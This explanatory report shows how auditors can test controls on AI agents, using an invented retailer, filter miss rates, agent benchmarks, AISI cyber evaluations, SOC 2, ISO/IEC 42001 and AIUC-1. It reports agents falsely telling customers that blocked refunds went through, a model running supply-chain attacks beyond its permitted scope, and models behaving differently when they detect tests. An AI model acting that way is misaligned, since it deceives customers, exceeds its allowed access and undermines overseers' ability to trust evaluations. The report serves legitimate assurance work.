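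The source of the test texts can also distort the result. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small model from the company Mistral scored about 97%, the highest score by a wide margin. Another Mistral model had written about a third of the harmful texts. After the researchers had those texts paraphrased, the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. An auditor should therefore avoid writing tests with a model from the same family as the filter being tested.

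The best source of realistic texts is the retailer's own conversations, but privacy rules may prevent the auditor from reading them. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tried to get around this by giving a second model labelled examples from other datasets and having it judge whether each of a filter's decisions was correct. The weakest of three filters was correct 58% of the time, and the second model judged its decisions correctly 84% of the time. For Qwen3Guard, the second model did better than simply assuming every decision was correct in only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on the set-up. The method could help an auditor decide where to look, but it is too unreliable to produce a miss rate on its own.

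Errors in marking the answers matter too. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao et al., 2026) found that the best commercial language models struggle to detect policy violations in long conversations. If a model marks the auditor's tests and notices only 80% of the filter's failures, the auditor has to divide the bound on the failure rate by 0.8, so 300 apparently clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.25%. As Brown points out, a model that judges an agent is itself an AI system that somebody has to test. Pharmacists are slower and more expensive, but the auditor should have them check at least a sample of the model's marks.

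A bound also no longer holds once the filter changes, and a newer version is not always better. Kang and colleagues tested successive versions of Llama Guard, Meta's filter, on rules from EU data protection law. Version 2 caught 60% of the violations, the larger version 3 model caught 25%, and version 4 caught 3%.

Attackers are the hardest problem because they don't choose their texts at random. An unusual phrasing that always gets past the filter may appear in only one in a million messages from ordinary customers, but an attacker who knows about it may use it in every message. All 19 filters in *Poly-Guard* remained vulnerable to attacks that software had refined by trial and error.

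### Fifty attempts

Repeated attempts improve even an unskilled person's chance of getting past a control. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A filter that passed 300 tests without a failure could still have that 1% failure rate, in which case it would fail against about four in ten of the customers who each try 50 times.

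In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A filter that always blocks a certain sentence will block it on the fiftieth attempt too, while someone who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) submits each harmful question to a model ten times and counts a failure if the model gives a usable answer even once. An auditor could report the retailer's results in the same way, next to the rate for a single attempt.

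Limiting the number of attempts is often easier than improving the filter. If the retailer passes a chat to an employee after five blocked messages, a customer's chance of getting past the filter falls from 39% to about 5%. An auditor can check this limit completely because it is a rule-based control, but a customer may get five more attempts by opening a new chat.

### Testing the whole agent

To test whether the agent as a whole follows the retailer's policy, which a filter test can't show, testers give it realistic tasks with working tools and examine what it did. In one of the 41 tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer's comment on a support ticket claims that the company has approved a 20% credit, but staff records show that the company refused it. An agent fails if it relies on the comment and promises the credit.

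Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation. The most common violation, found in 290 runs, was a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, the gateway refused a change and the model then told the customer or a colleague that it had gone through. At the retailer, the gateway could correctly block the $240 refund for the coffee machine while the agent told the customer that the money was on its way. The refund log would show no violation, so the auditor also has to read the agent's replies.

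The researchers recorded task completion as well as violations, because an agent can have a low violation rate without doing its work correctly. For example, an agent that refuses every request breaks few rules but completes no tasks. Some tasks had a safe twin, a similar task in which the risky action was allowed.

Putting the policy in the agent's instructions is not reliable enough to count as a control. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested two models on 200 computer security incidents, with and without the policy text, for 800 runs. Adding the text slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the violations involved rules that required someone's approval. A fixed-rule check outside the model reduced the risk without narrowing the range of tasks the agents covered, which supports the retailer's choice of a gateway rule for refunds.

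An agent can also break a rule because it lacks the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studied 600 runs by five models in which the tools returned ordinary business data without the information needed to apply the policy. For example, the retailer's fraud team might have frozen an account but recorded the freeze in a system the agent can't read. A test environment without frozen accounts would never reveal this problem.

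Wu and Gong first labelled each scenario as a violation or a safe case, then read all 600 runs and changed 32 labels (5.3%). Errors on that scale would be too large for a test meant to support a failure rate below 1%. Testers therefore have to judge what the agent did in each run instead of assuming that a dangerous scenario produced a violation.

The tests also have to cover every clause of the policy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) numbers the clauses in a policy and uses a language model to identify which ones each test scenario involves. An auditor could use the results to find clauses with no tests. At the retailer, 500 test conversations about refunds would not test the rule about other customers' data.

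### Which controls were on

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. AISI gave the model security tasks in a simulation and recorded whether the model attacked software outside the permitted area. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

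AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this behaviour, so the 29.2% applies to the model without one of the protections in OpenAI's product. Nobody can calculate the product's rate without knowing how many of those attacks the classifiers would have stopped. The result can still help a company decide how much it depends on the classifiers, because it shows what the model may do if they fail. AISI also cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

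In a July exercise with 122 runs, AISI deliberately switched off the developers' classifiers and gave the agents internet access to reproduce the conditions of a capable attacker. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that neither of the models involved in the incident that followed was on sale in the configuration tested.

A later AISI test shows why the test conditions matter too. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A reader who knows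 only the success rate might conclude that the released product could break into any company, which the test didn't measure.

For an ordinary filter, a single setting can matter as much as the choice of product. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode that treats "controversial" texts as harmful and a loose mode that lets them through. In *BELLS-O*, it caught 94.9% of harmful requests in strict mode but would have caught 82.3% in loose mode. When a general-purpose model acts as the filter, its instructions matter. With longer instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1% with one of the two longer versions.

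Testing with every control on can also mislead, because the auditor can't tell which control prevented the violations. Suppose 1,000 customers ask the retailer's agent about medicines. The model gives medical advice in 200 of its draft replies, and the filter misses 10% of those, so 20 customers receive advice. An auditor who tested only the complete agent would find a failure rate of 2% and might credit the filter with stopping 98% of violations. If the model gave advice in 600 drafts, the same filter would miss 60.

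The auditor should test the complete agent, the filter alone and, where possible, the model without the filter. For each result, the auditor should record which controls were on, whether they blocked violations or only logged them, and the other settings in use. The auditor can then compare this record with the production settings for the same period. If the test ran in strict mode and the live agent ran in loose mode, the result doesn't support a claim about the live agent.

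### What deeper technical access adds

Many commercial filters return only a decision to allow or block, as both Kang and colleagues and Faulkner and colleagues note. That is enough for most of the tests described so far. Scores, thresholds and documentation support further conclusions:

| The auditor has | It supports conclusions about | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Misses, false alarms and consistency on the tested texts, and what happens when the filter fails | Why the filter missed a text, and how close it came to missing others |
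| Scores as well | How close each decision was to going the other way | Whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation |
| Scores and thresholds | How misses and false alarms would change at another strictness | How the filter treats kinds of text missing from the test |
| Documentation of the classifier | Which languages and subjects the vendor built it for, and which weaknesses it knows about | Whether the filter performs as documented |
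| Live signals from each safeguard, and a model without safeguards | Which safeguard stopped an attack, and what happens if one fails | Attacks that nobody has thought of |

Suppose two filters block any text that scores above 0.5, and both block all 300 test texts. One scores the texts around 0.9 and the other around 0.55. An auditor who sees only the decisions can't tell the filters apart, but one who also sees the scores can tell that a small change in wording, or a small update by the vendor, could cause the second filter to miss many of these texts.

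Documentation mainly helps the auditor choose better tests. If the vendor writes that it trained the filter on English and Spanish, the auditor can put more Portuguese texts in the sample. Without documentation, the auditor has to find such gaps by trial and error, and may run out of time first.

Some evidence suggests that deeper access helps testers find more weaknesses. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse when it could use models without the usual refusals and read the safety monitor's reasoning. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation understand how the product worked. The center's testers later found two weaknesses in the released version and combined them with another technique into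 an attack that worked about half the time. Neither account shows what the same testers would have found through the public interface, and OpenAI was describing its own partnership.

An auditor can test the retailer's claim about a 15% miss rate through the public interface if the vendor confirms that the filter stayed the same. The auditor would want every kind of access in the table to test a claim that no customer can trick the agent into revealing another customer's address, and even that would not be enough to prove it.

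### The objection that no test is enough

Critics can reasonably object that no finite number of tests proves a system safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested.

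Agents may also behave differently during a test. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment in which the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. The retailer's auditor should therefore test the agent through ordinary customer accounts with plausible order histories. A filter that receives only the text of a reply has much less information to distinguish a test from a real conversation.

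The objection defeats a claim of perfect safety, but assurance requires only a stated tolerance, a description of the conditions, and enough evidence that the control meets that tolerance. A finite test can support the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that on 12 February the medical filter missed no more than 15% of replies like those in the sample. Brown similarly argues that testers need a precise requirement and a defined range of inputs.

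The percentage of test attacks that a control blocks is not very useful when attackers adapt, because there is no fixed set of attacks to sample from. The auditor can instead report how much effort testers put into defeating the control, for example that three experienced testers with a given level of access spent two weeks and found no way to obtain another customer's data. Readers can then judge whether a likely attacker would try harder.

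Some tolerances are also too strict to test in practice. If the retailer accepted no more than ten misses in 100,000 because a wrong dose could kill someone, it would need about 30,000 tests without a miss. At two minutes each, pharmacists would spend 1,000 hours labelling the texts, and a single classifier update could make the result out of date. The retailer would do better to have a pharmacist answer questions about medicines.

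## What a SOC 2 report can and cannot say

Many business customers ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, but few ask for a miss rate. In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination, an independent accountant checks the controls that a service company uses to run its systems and protect its customers' data. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, publishes the criteria. *Moving Beyond Checkbox Diligence With SOC Reports* cites Eric Ratcliffe, a partner at an accounting firm that performs these examinations, who says they suit any vendor that handles customer data, mostly in dealings between businesses. His own firm hires a competitor to examine it every year.

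Suppose the retailer lets smaller shops sell through its website, and its agent now serves their customers too. The shops want proof that the agent is under control, so the retailer commissions a SOC 2 report.

### From description to opinion

The examination has six steps:

1. The retailer's management sets the scope. It decides which system the auditor will examine and which of five categories to include. Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* lists them as security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. Nearly every examination includes security.
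2. Management writes a description of the system. It covers the software, people, procedures and data, the main promises to customers, and the outside companies that the retailer depends on.
3. Management signs an assertion, a statement that the description is accurate and that the controls are good enough to keep those promises. The yardstick is the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, a list of what controls should achieve, such as restricting access and testing changes before release.
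4. The auditor tests the controls, for example by inspecting records or performing a control again.
5. The auditor notes an exception wherever a control did not work as described. Management can add an explanation.
6. The auditor gives an opinion. It can be clean, qualified (clean except for a stated problem) or adverse. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give one.

An auditor can issue a clean opinion despite finding several exceptions if the auditor judges that they were minor or that other controls made up for them. The shops should therefore read the list of tests as well as the opinion.

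In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor concludes whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also concludes whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months. If the auditor found the $200 refund limit correctly set up on 1 March, a Type 1 report for that date could be clean even though an administrator put the gateway in log-only mode for an afternoon in May. A Type 2 report for January to June would cover that afternoon, but the auditor could still miss the change.

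Auditors often work from samples. In the invented half-year of refunds, the agent issued 9,959 refunds, and ten of them broke the policy. An auditor who picks 25 refunds at random has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one of the ten. Comparing the whole ledger with the approvals would find them all, and would take a computer little extra work. The shops should check whether the auditor sampled the refunds or compared them all.

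For software that applies the same rule every time, auditors commonly test one case of each kind, then check that nobody changed the software during the period the report covers. This is sound for the refund limit but not for the medical filter, because one blocked reply is almost no evidence that the next will be blocked, and the retailer can't show that the classifier stayed the same.

Auditors have had little official guidance on this difference. *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026), from the audit firm Schellman, found no authoritative AICPA guidance. Schellman's auditors would apply the principles they use for other infrastructure and examine access, data handling, configuration and system design. These are sensible things to check, but an auditor could check them all without testing the filter on any questions about cough syrup.

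Outside the United States, an auditor would normally do this work under the international standard ISAE 3000, which sets rules for the auditor but contains no security criteria. The auditor and the client have to supply the criteria themselves, and they may well use the AICPA's.

### Controls that belong to someone else

The retailer doesn't run its own filter, so it has to decide how to treat the vendor in its description. If the retailer needs the vendor's controls to keep its promises to the shops, the vendor is a subservice organisation, which is roughly an outsourced part of the retailer's own system. The retailer can report on a subservice organisation in two ways.

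Under the inclusive method, the retailer's description includes the vendor's relevant controls, and the retailer's auditor tests them. The vendor has to give the auditor access and sign its own assertion. A small supplier might agree to this, but a cloud company with many thousands of customers has good reason to refuse, since each customer could send a different auditor to examine the same classifier.

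Under the carve-out method, the description names the vendor and the service, but the examination excludes the vendor's controls. The retailer lists the controls it assumes the vendor has, such as testing updates before release. The auditor doesn't test those controls but does test how the retailer monitors the vendor. Usually that means checking that someone at the retailer obtained and read the vendor's own SOC 2 report.

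A service company can also pass responsibility to its customers by listing complementary user entity controls, which customers must operate for the service to work as promised. The vendor might expect the retailer to choose suitable filter settings. The retailer, in turn, might expect each shop to say which of its products are medicines.

| Arrangement | Who operates the control | What the retailer's auditor does |
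|---|---|---|
| Inclusive method | The vendor | Tests it at the vendor |
| Carve-out method | The vendor | Tests only the retailer's oversight of the vendor |
| Customer-operated control | The shops | Checks that the description lists it |

A retailer can also hide the problem by mistake. If it classes the filter's supplier as an ordinary vendor, like an office furniture company, the description need not list the controls the retailer assumes the supplier operates. The auditor should challenge that classification, because the filter is the retailer's only control for its rule on medical advice.

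### Two clean reports and an untested filter

In this invented case, the vendor and the retailer both have clean Type 2 reports, and the retailer has carved out the vendor.

The vendor's auditor tested who could change the classifier. Every change in the sample, including the update of 14 April, had a reviewer's approval and a passing result on the vendor's internal tests. The vendor wrote in its list of customer-operated controls that customers must evaluate whether the filters suit their own use. The auditor had no reason to measure how well the filter recognised medical advice, because the vendor had never promised a particular recognition rate.

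The retailer's auditor confirmed that the agent used version 7 of the guardrail, that a manager had approved its settings, and that an employee had read the vendor's report and filed it. The auditor did not test the classifier because it was carved out of the audit.

| Question | Vendor's auditor | Retailer's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Could unauthorised staff change the classifier? | Tested | Relied on the retailer's review of the vendor's report |
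| Did the agent use the approved settings? | Outside the scope | Tested |
| Did the retailer's software send replies to the filter? | Outside the scope | Tested on a sample |
| How much medical advice did the filter miss? | Left to the customer | Left to the vendor |

After 14 April the filter missed 18% of violations, above the retailer's limit of 15%. Both auditors did what their engagements required, and neither opinion is wrong. But a shop owner who sees two clean reports will probably assume one of the auditors tested the filter.

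The employee who filed the vendor's report should have noticed in it that the vendor expected customers to evaluate the filter, and asked who at the retailer was doing so. A good auditor would compare the vendor's list of customer-operated controls with the retailer's actual controls, line by line. If nobody at the retailer evaluates the filter, the retailer's controls have a design gap, which the auditor can report without the vendor's help.

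The reports may also cover different periods. If the vendor's report ends on 31 March and the retailer's on 30 June, the April update falls outside the vendor's report. Vendors often address such a gap with a letter in which management states that nothing important has changed. No auditor examines that letter, and management may not consider a routine classifier update important.

The vendor's report is still useful. The retailer can't inspect how the vendor approves updates, who can read customers' chats, or whether the vendor keeps its logs safe, and a Type 2 report is the best evidence most customers will get on those points. A vendor whose staff could change the classifier without review would be much more dangerous than one whose classifier had a mediocre miss rate but whose releases were orderly.

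### What "in scope" means

Cloud vendors commonly publish lists of the products that their SOC reports cover, and a salesperson may point to the list when a customer asks about guardrails. If the agent platform is on the list, the retailer knows that the audit covered the platform, but not whether the auditor looked at the filters, which may be one feature among dozens. The full report has those details, but vendors usually give it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. The public version, a SOC 3 report, omits the individual tests.

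With the full report in hand, the retailer should look for answers to these questions:

- Does the description mention the filters, or only the platform?
- Did the vendor include processing integrity, or only categories such as security and availability?
- Does the period cover the date when the feature came out? AWS extended its filters to agents' actions in June 2026, so no report on an earlier period can cover that feature.
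- Does any test concern the filter's decisions, or do they all concern access, changes and uptime?

The last question matters most because, if the auditor tested only access, changes and uptime, the retailer has evidence that the vendor runs the filter carefully but none about how often the filter is right.

### Can a vendor's safety policy serve as criteria?

An auditor could give an opinion on the filter's decisions if there were definite criteria to measure them against. The US attestation standards require criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. ISAE 3000's list is worded differently but serves the same purpose. The report's users must also have access to the criteria, since a conclusion that the filter "met the criteria" is useless to a shop owner who can't find out what they were.

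Suppose the vendor's published safety policy contains the sentence "Our filters block harmful medical content." It fails on every count, but the retailer could write a version that passes:

| Quality | Problem with the vendor's sentence | What the retailer could write |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A sensible dose recommendation may be harmless and still break the retailer's rule | The retailer's own definition of medical advice applies |
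| Objective | The vendor's staff decide what counts as harmful | Two pharmacists mark each text without seeing the filter's decision |
| Measurable | It gives no rate and no method | The filter misses at most 15% of at least 400 violating replies, at the live agent's settings |
| Complete | It leaves out languages, false alarms and updates | The sample covers every language the agent uses, false alarms have a limit too, and the retailer repeats the test after each known update |

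Companies may write their own criteria, and many do, so a criterion doesn't fail just because a vendor wrote it. The auditor has to judge whether a company's own criteria are suitable, with more care than for criteria that a professional body developed in public and opened to comment.

The more serious risk is a criterion that looks rigorous but tests very little. A vendor could write that its filter "blocks at least 95% of the texts in our reference set". This criterion is measurable, because two auditors would get the same answer. But if the vendor chose the texts, tuned the classifier on them and keeps them secret, the result is little use to a shop with Portuguese customers. An auditor should reject the criterion for a report meant for such shops, because it is neither relevant to their use nor complete. The vendor could fix it by having an outsider choose the texts and by publishing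 their languages and subjects, but not the texts.

Rules written for a machine often meet these requirements more easily. For example, the rule "The gateway denies any refund above $200 unless an employee has approved that order and amount" is already relevant, objective and measurable. It is incomplete only if money can be paid out some other way.

### Adding the agent's behaviour to a SOC 2 examination

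The AICPA allows a company to add subject matter and criteria to a SOC 2 examination, an arrangement accountants call SOC 2+. Companies mostly use it to cover an established security or privacy framework in the same report. The retailer could also use it to add its three rules for the agent, as long as the criteria are suitable and the auditor can get the evidence.

The retailer would have to choose between two kinds of criterion for the medical rule:

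- A criterion about a control: "Every month the retailer tests the filter on at least 400 marked replies, and within five days of a miss rate above 15% it sends questions about medicines to employees."
- A criterion about a result: "The filter missed no more than 15% of violations throughout the period."

In the invented six months, the retailer could meet the first criterion and fail the second. If the May test showed 18% and employees took over the medicine questions two days later, the control worked as designed, even though the filter had been over the limit for several weeks before anyone knew. A shop owner who cares about what customers were told wants the second criterion. The first is easier to audit because the auditor can inspect the monthly results and repeat one of the tests. It also gives the retailer a reason to react quickly.

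Finance departments have moved towards the first kind. In June 2026, FEI (2026), an association of financial executives, published a framework for companies that use AI in financial reporting. It recommends validating outcomes instead of trying to audit the inner workings of a "black box", and offers four kinds of control:

- People review the system's output at important decision points.
- The company compares the system's answers with known correct answers on a curated set of test data.
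- A second, independent model handles the same cases, and staff investigate where the two disagree.
- Staff monitor trends and look for anomalies.

The second of these is the pharmacists' test. The third is cheaper but less reliable, so the retailer should use a second model only to choose which replies the pharmacists read. Controllers and chief accounting officers at large companies, whose controls auditors examine, helped write the framework, and they have an interest in methods that are practical for companies. Still, the approach suits a rented filter well because the retailer can do all of it without seeing the classifier.

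The retailer may not need added criteria. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* places AI controls, including continuous checks of a model's performance, accuracy and anomalous behaviour, under the existing processing integrity category. That category covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with proper authorisation, in line with the company's promises. The weakness is that the company writes those promises. If a retailer promises the shops only "reasonable efforts to avoid medical advice", its auditor has almost nothing to test. A promised miss rate of at most 15% would give the auditor a specific limit that the retailer could fail to meet.

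Either route also requires skills that an accounting firm may lack. The auditor would have to hire pharmacists, check their marking and design a valid sample. The AICPA already has concerns about quality in ordinary engagements. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the AICPA is asking peer reviewers, who inspect accounting firms' work, to look for the risks that come with higher volumes of SOC 2 reports. A specialised product may spread the cost of such expertise. The AICPA is piloting one for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

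### The draft criteria of October 2026

The current criteria date from 2017. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged. On 28 October 2026, the AICPA proposed a full update and asked for comments by 15 January 2027, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

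Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some that are no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention. It also contains new points of focus on AI:

- AI governance
- model monitoring
- prompt manipulation
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from
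- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- management of training data
- risks from automated decision-making

Several of these apply directly to the retailer. The vendor's prompt-attack filter is meant to stop prompt manipulation, and model monitoring could cover the retailer's weekly test for changes in the classifier. An auditor working from this list would have a reason to ask about both the filter and the weekly test.

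However, a point of focus only illustrates what a company might consider in meeting a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says of the earlier guidance that a company's controls need not address every point. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Unless the AICPA changes that principle, the auditor could accept the retailer's controls even if nobody monitored the filter, as long as other controls met the relevant criterion.

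The topics also don't specify how well a control must perform. One company might test its filter every week against pharmacists' answers and act when misses exceed 15%, while another might have an employee glance at a chart of blocked messages once a month. Both could tell an auditor that they monitor their models. The draft would make auditors more likely to ask about monitoring, but each company would still decide how good its monitoring has to be.

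If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them early. A shop that receives a SOC 2 report in 2027 should therefore check which edition of the criteria the auditor used.

Two other proposals could matter as much for rented filters. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA asked for comments in November 2026 on new criteria for the system description. Readers learn from this description that the retailer has carved out its vendor. If companies had to state there which AI controls they rent and who tests them, every shop could see the empty row in the example.

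Earlier in 2026, the AICPA also proposed changes to the attestation standards, which govern how auditors do their work. *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, by the compliance company Bright Defense, points out that the changes do not revise the Trust Services Criteria. The company expects auditors to pay more attention to whether their evidence is complete and reliable, though the final rules may differ. For the retailer's auditor, that would mean asking how the vendor produced its log of blocked replies before relying on it.

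Anyone who wants SOC 2 reports to cover rented filters could ask the AICPA for a criterion that requires a company relying on a classifier to measure the classifier's errors on cases with known answers, set an error limit in advance, and measure again after each known update. If another company runs the classifier, the description should name who does the measuring. The vendor could still keep its classifier secret, but the vendor and its customer could no longer both get clean reports when neither had measured the miss rate.

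## Certificates for AI management and for individual agents

The shops that sell through the retailer's website might ask for a certificate as well as a SOC 2 report. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, while an AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a catalogue of AI controls with separate guidelines for different companies in the supply chain.

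### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system isn't software. It consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to decide which AI risks to accept and how to reduce the others. At the retailer, it would work roughly like this:

1. Management adopts an AI policy and names the people responsible for it.
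2. Staff assess the risks of each AI system and its possible effects on people. For the customer-service agent, they would list wrong medical advice.
3. Staff choose controls and compare them with the 38 reference controls in the standard's annex. In a statement of applicability, they record which controls the company uses, which it leaves out, and why.
4. The company operates the controls, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

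The certifier reads documents, interviews people and samples records to check that these routines meet the standard and that staff follow them. Certificates last three years. The first follow-up audit typically comes 9 to 12 months after certification and the second after 21 to 24 months, according to the training site startiso's *Module 5*.

A certificate's wording can be very general. The accounting firm Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives sample wording for a made-up software company. The sample covers the management system behind the company's platform, including the "deployment, monitoring, and continuous improvement of AI models", and cites version 2.0 of the statement of applicability. The sample includes no model version, filter or error rate. A buyer should ask for the cited statement, because it shows which controls the company left out.

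Several controls in the annex are relevant to a rented filter. The company must divide responsibilities between itself, its suppliers and its customers, and have a process for checking that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. It must also decide what technical information its users, partners and regulators need, and keep event logs at least while the system is in use. The retailer could probably meet the supplier requirement by having the vendor fill in a questionnaire once a year. None of these controls specifically requires the retailer to obtain the classifier's build number or miss rate.

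ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for organisations that certify management systems, including requirements for their auditors' competence. Accreditation bodies check these certifiers. ANAB, the American body, accredited the audit firm Schellman as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, according to Schellman (2026). These checks make it more likely that the retailer's auditor understands AI, but they don't set a standard that the retailer's agent must meet.

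### A certified company with a failing filter

Suppose the retailer earned its certificate in January, and its procedures require a test of the medical filter every quarter. As before, the vendor's update of 14 April raises the miss rate from 10% to 18%, above the retailer's limit. The retailer's own tests in February and May reveal the increase. On 7 May, employees take over all questions about medicines.

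The certifier returns in November, reads both test results and the record of what the retailer did, and correctly concludes that the management system works, because the retailer found a problem and fixed it, as the standard requires. But if the model drafted ten replies containing medical advice each day, about 41 reached customers in the 23 days between the update and the fix. The old classifier would have let about 23 through.

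A less careful retailer could also keep its certificate. Its management might decide, and properly record, that a 40% miss rate for the filter is acceptable. The certifier can question whether the risk assessment behind that decision was sound, but the standard sets no maximum miss rate.

The certificate is still useful, because a company without such routines might not have tested the filter in May at all. It would also have fewer of the records an auditor needs, such as dated test results and the reasons for each change.

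### Four roles around one filter

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix lists controls for companies that build or use AI. For version 1.1, released in June 2026, the Alliance wrote guidelines that apply the same controls to different roles. A model provider develops and trains models. An orchestrated service provider runs models and connects them to other software, an application provider builds the finished product, and an AI customer uses it.

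One company can have several roles. The retailer is a customer of its vendor but an application provider to the shops. The vendor trains the classifier and also runs the service that applies it. For the medical filter, the work could divide like this:

| Role | Who has it | What an auditor could examine there |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The vendor, for the classifier | Training data, tests before release, the history of builds |
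| Orchestrated service provider | The vendor, for the guardrail service | Which build runs in each region, what happens when the service is overloaded |
| Application provider | The retailer | The filter's settings, whether every reply goes through it, its miss rate on the retailer's own texts |
| AI customer | The shops | Whether they told the retailer which of their products are medicines |

The table applies the Cloud Security Alliance's division to the invented case, but its guidelines are broader. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* directs auditors to evidence on model governance, training data, secure development and how models are managed over their lifetime. For companies that run models as a service, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* extends audit policies to the infrastructure and the connections between programs.

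The division helps an auditor send each question to the team that can answer it. The team that runs the guardrail service may not know which languages the classifier was trained on, and the team that trained the classifier may not know that one region still uses an old build. If the auditor sends both questions to the vendor's sales department, they may never reach either team.

The AI customer is in the most awkward position. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) makes the customer responsible for designing, implementing and enforcing controls on AI risks within its own organisation. The retailer, as the vendor's customer, can choose the filter's settings and test the results, but it can't design or repair the classifier.

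Vendor updates can also go untested. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to confirm that audit procedures are part of a company's software release process. For the retailer, this could mean releasing a new guardrail version only after the filter passes the pharmacists' test. But the vendor's update of 14 April never goes through the retailer's release process, so it wouldn't trigger the test. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* also call for an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, but the retailer can carry out an assessment after a change only if it knows about the change.

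### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 addresses the retailer's question more directly because it applies to a specific agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the standard in 2025. AIUC reproduced the July 2026 release's requirements and controls in *Response to Consultation*, its submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

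That release has 51 requirements in force, in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and usually some that it may have. Some whole requirements are optional, including those for monitoring AI risks and for flagging high-risk outputs to a person.

All three of the retailer's rules have a counterpart in the text:

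- For refunds, the company should restrict the agent to approved tools, cap transactions and log every tool call. Human approval of sensitive actions is a "may".
- For customer data, it should keep customers' data separate and prevent personal data from leaking through outputs and logs.
- For medical advice, it should block outputs outside the agent's purpose, and AIUC gives healthcare advice as an example.

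AIUC also gives the hypothetical example of a refund. The company shows the list of approved tools, the transaction limit and the log of tool calls. An independent tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The report lists the criteria for passing, the failures, the fixes and the remaining risk. The company using the agent decides whether that risk is acceptable.

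This is a good outline for auditing the refund rule, but AIUC-1 doesn't set the amount of the cap. An agent that can pay up to $5,000 without approval also has a transaction cap, so the auditor still has to compare the cap with the retailer's stated policy.

A company can add its own rules to the tests through its risk taxonomy, which lists the harms its agent could cause and the severity of each. AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test the additional high-risk outputs on that list at least every three months. An entry such as "recommends a dose that is not on the packaging" would give the retailer's testers a definite rule to test, while "unsafe advice" alone would leave them to decide what counts.

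The evidence for individual controls can be thin. In an older copy of the standard on the website myctrl.tools, the typical evidence for logging is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, which may include sample entries. A screenshot shows that logging was on at one moment, but it would not reveal the 75 refunds in the invented half-year that had no decision record. For tests of tool calls, the evidence is a report, and *Third-party testing of tool calls* on myctrl.tools lists the tests as mandatory every three months.

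### The requirements that matter for rented controls

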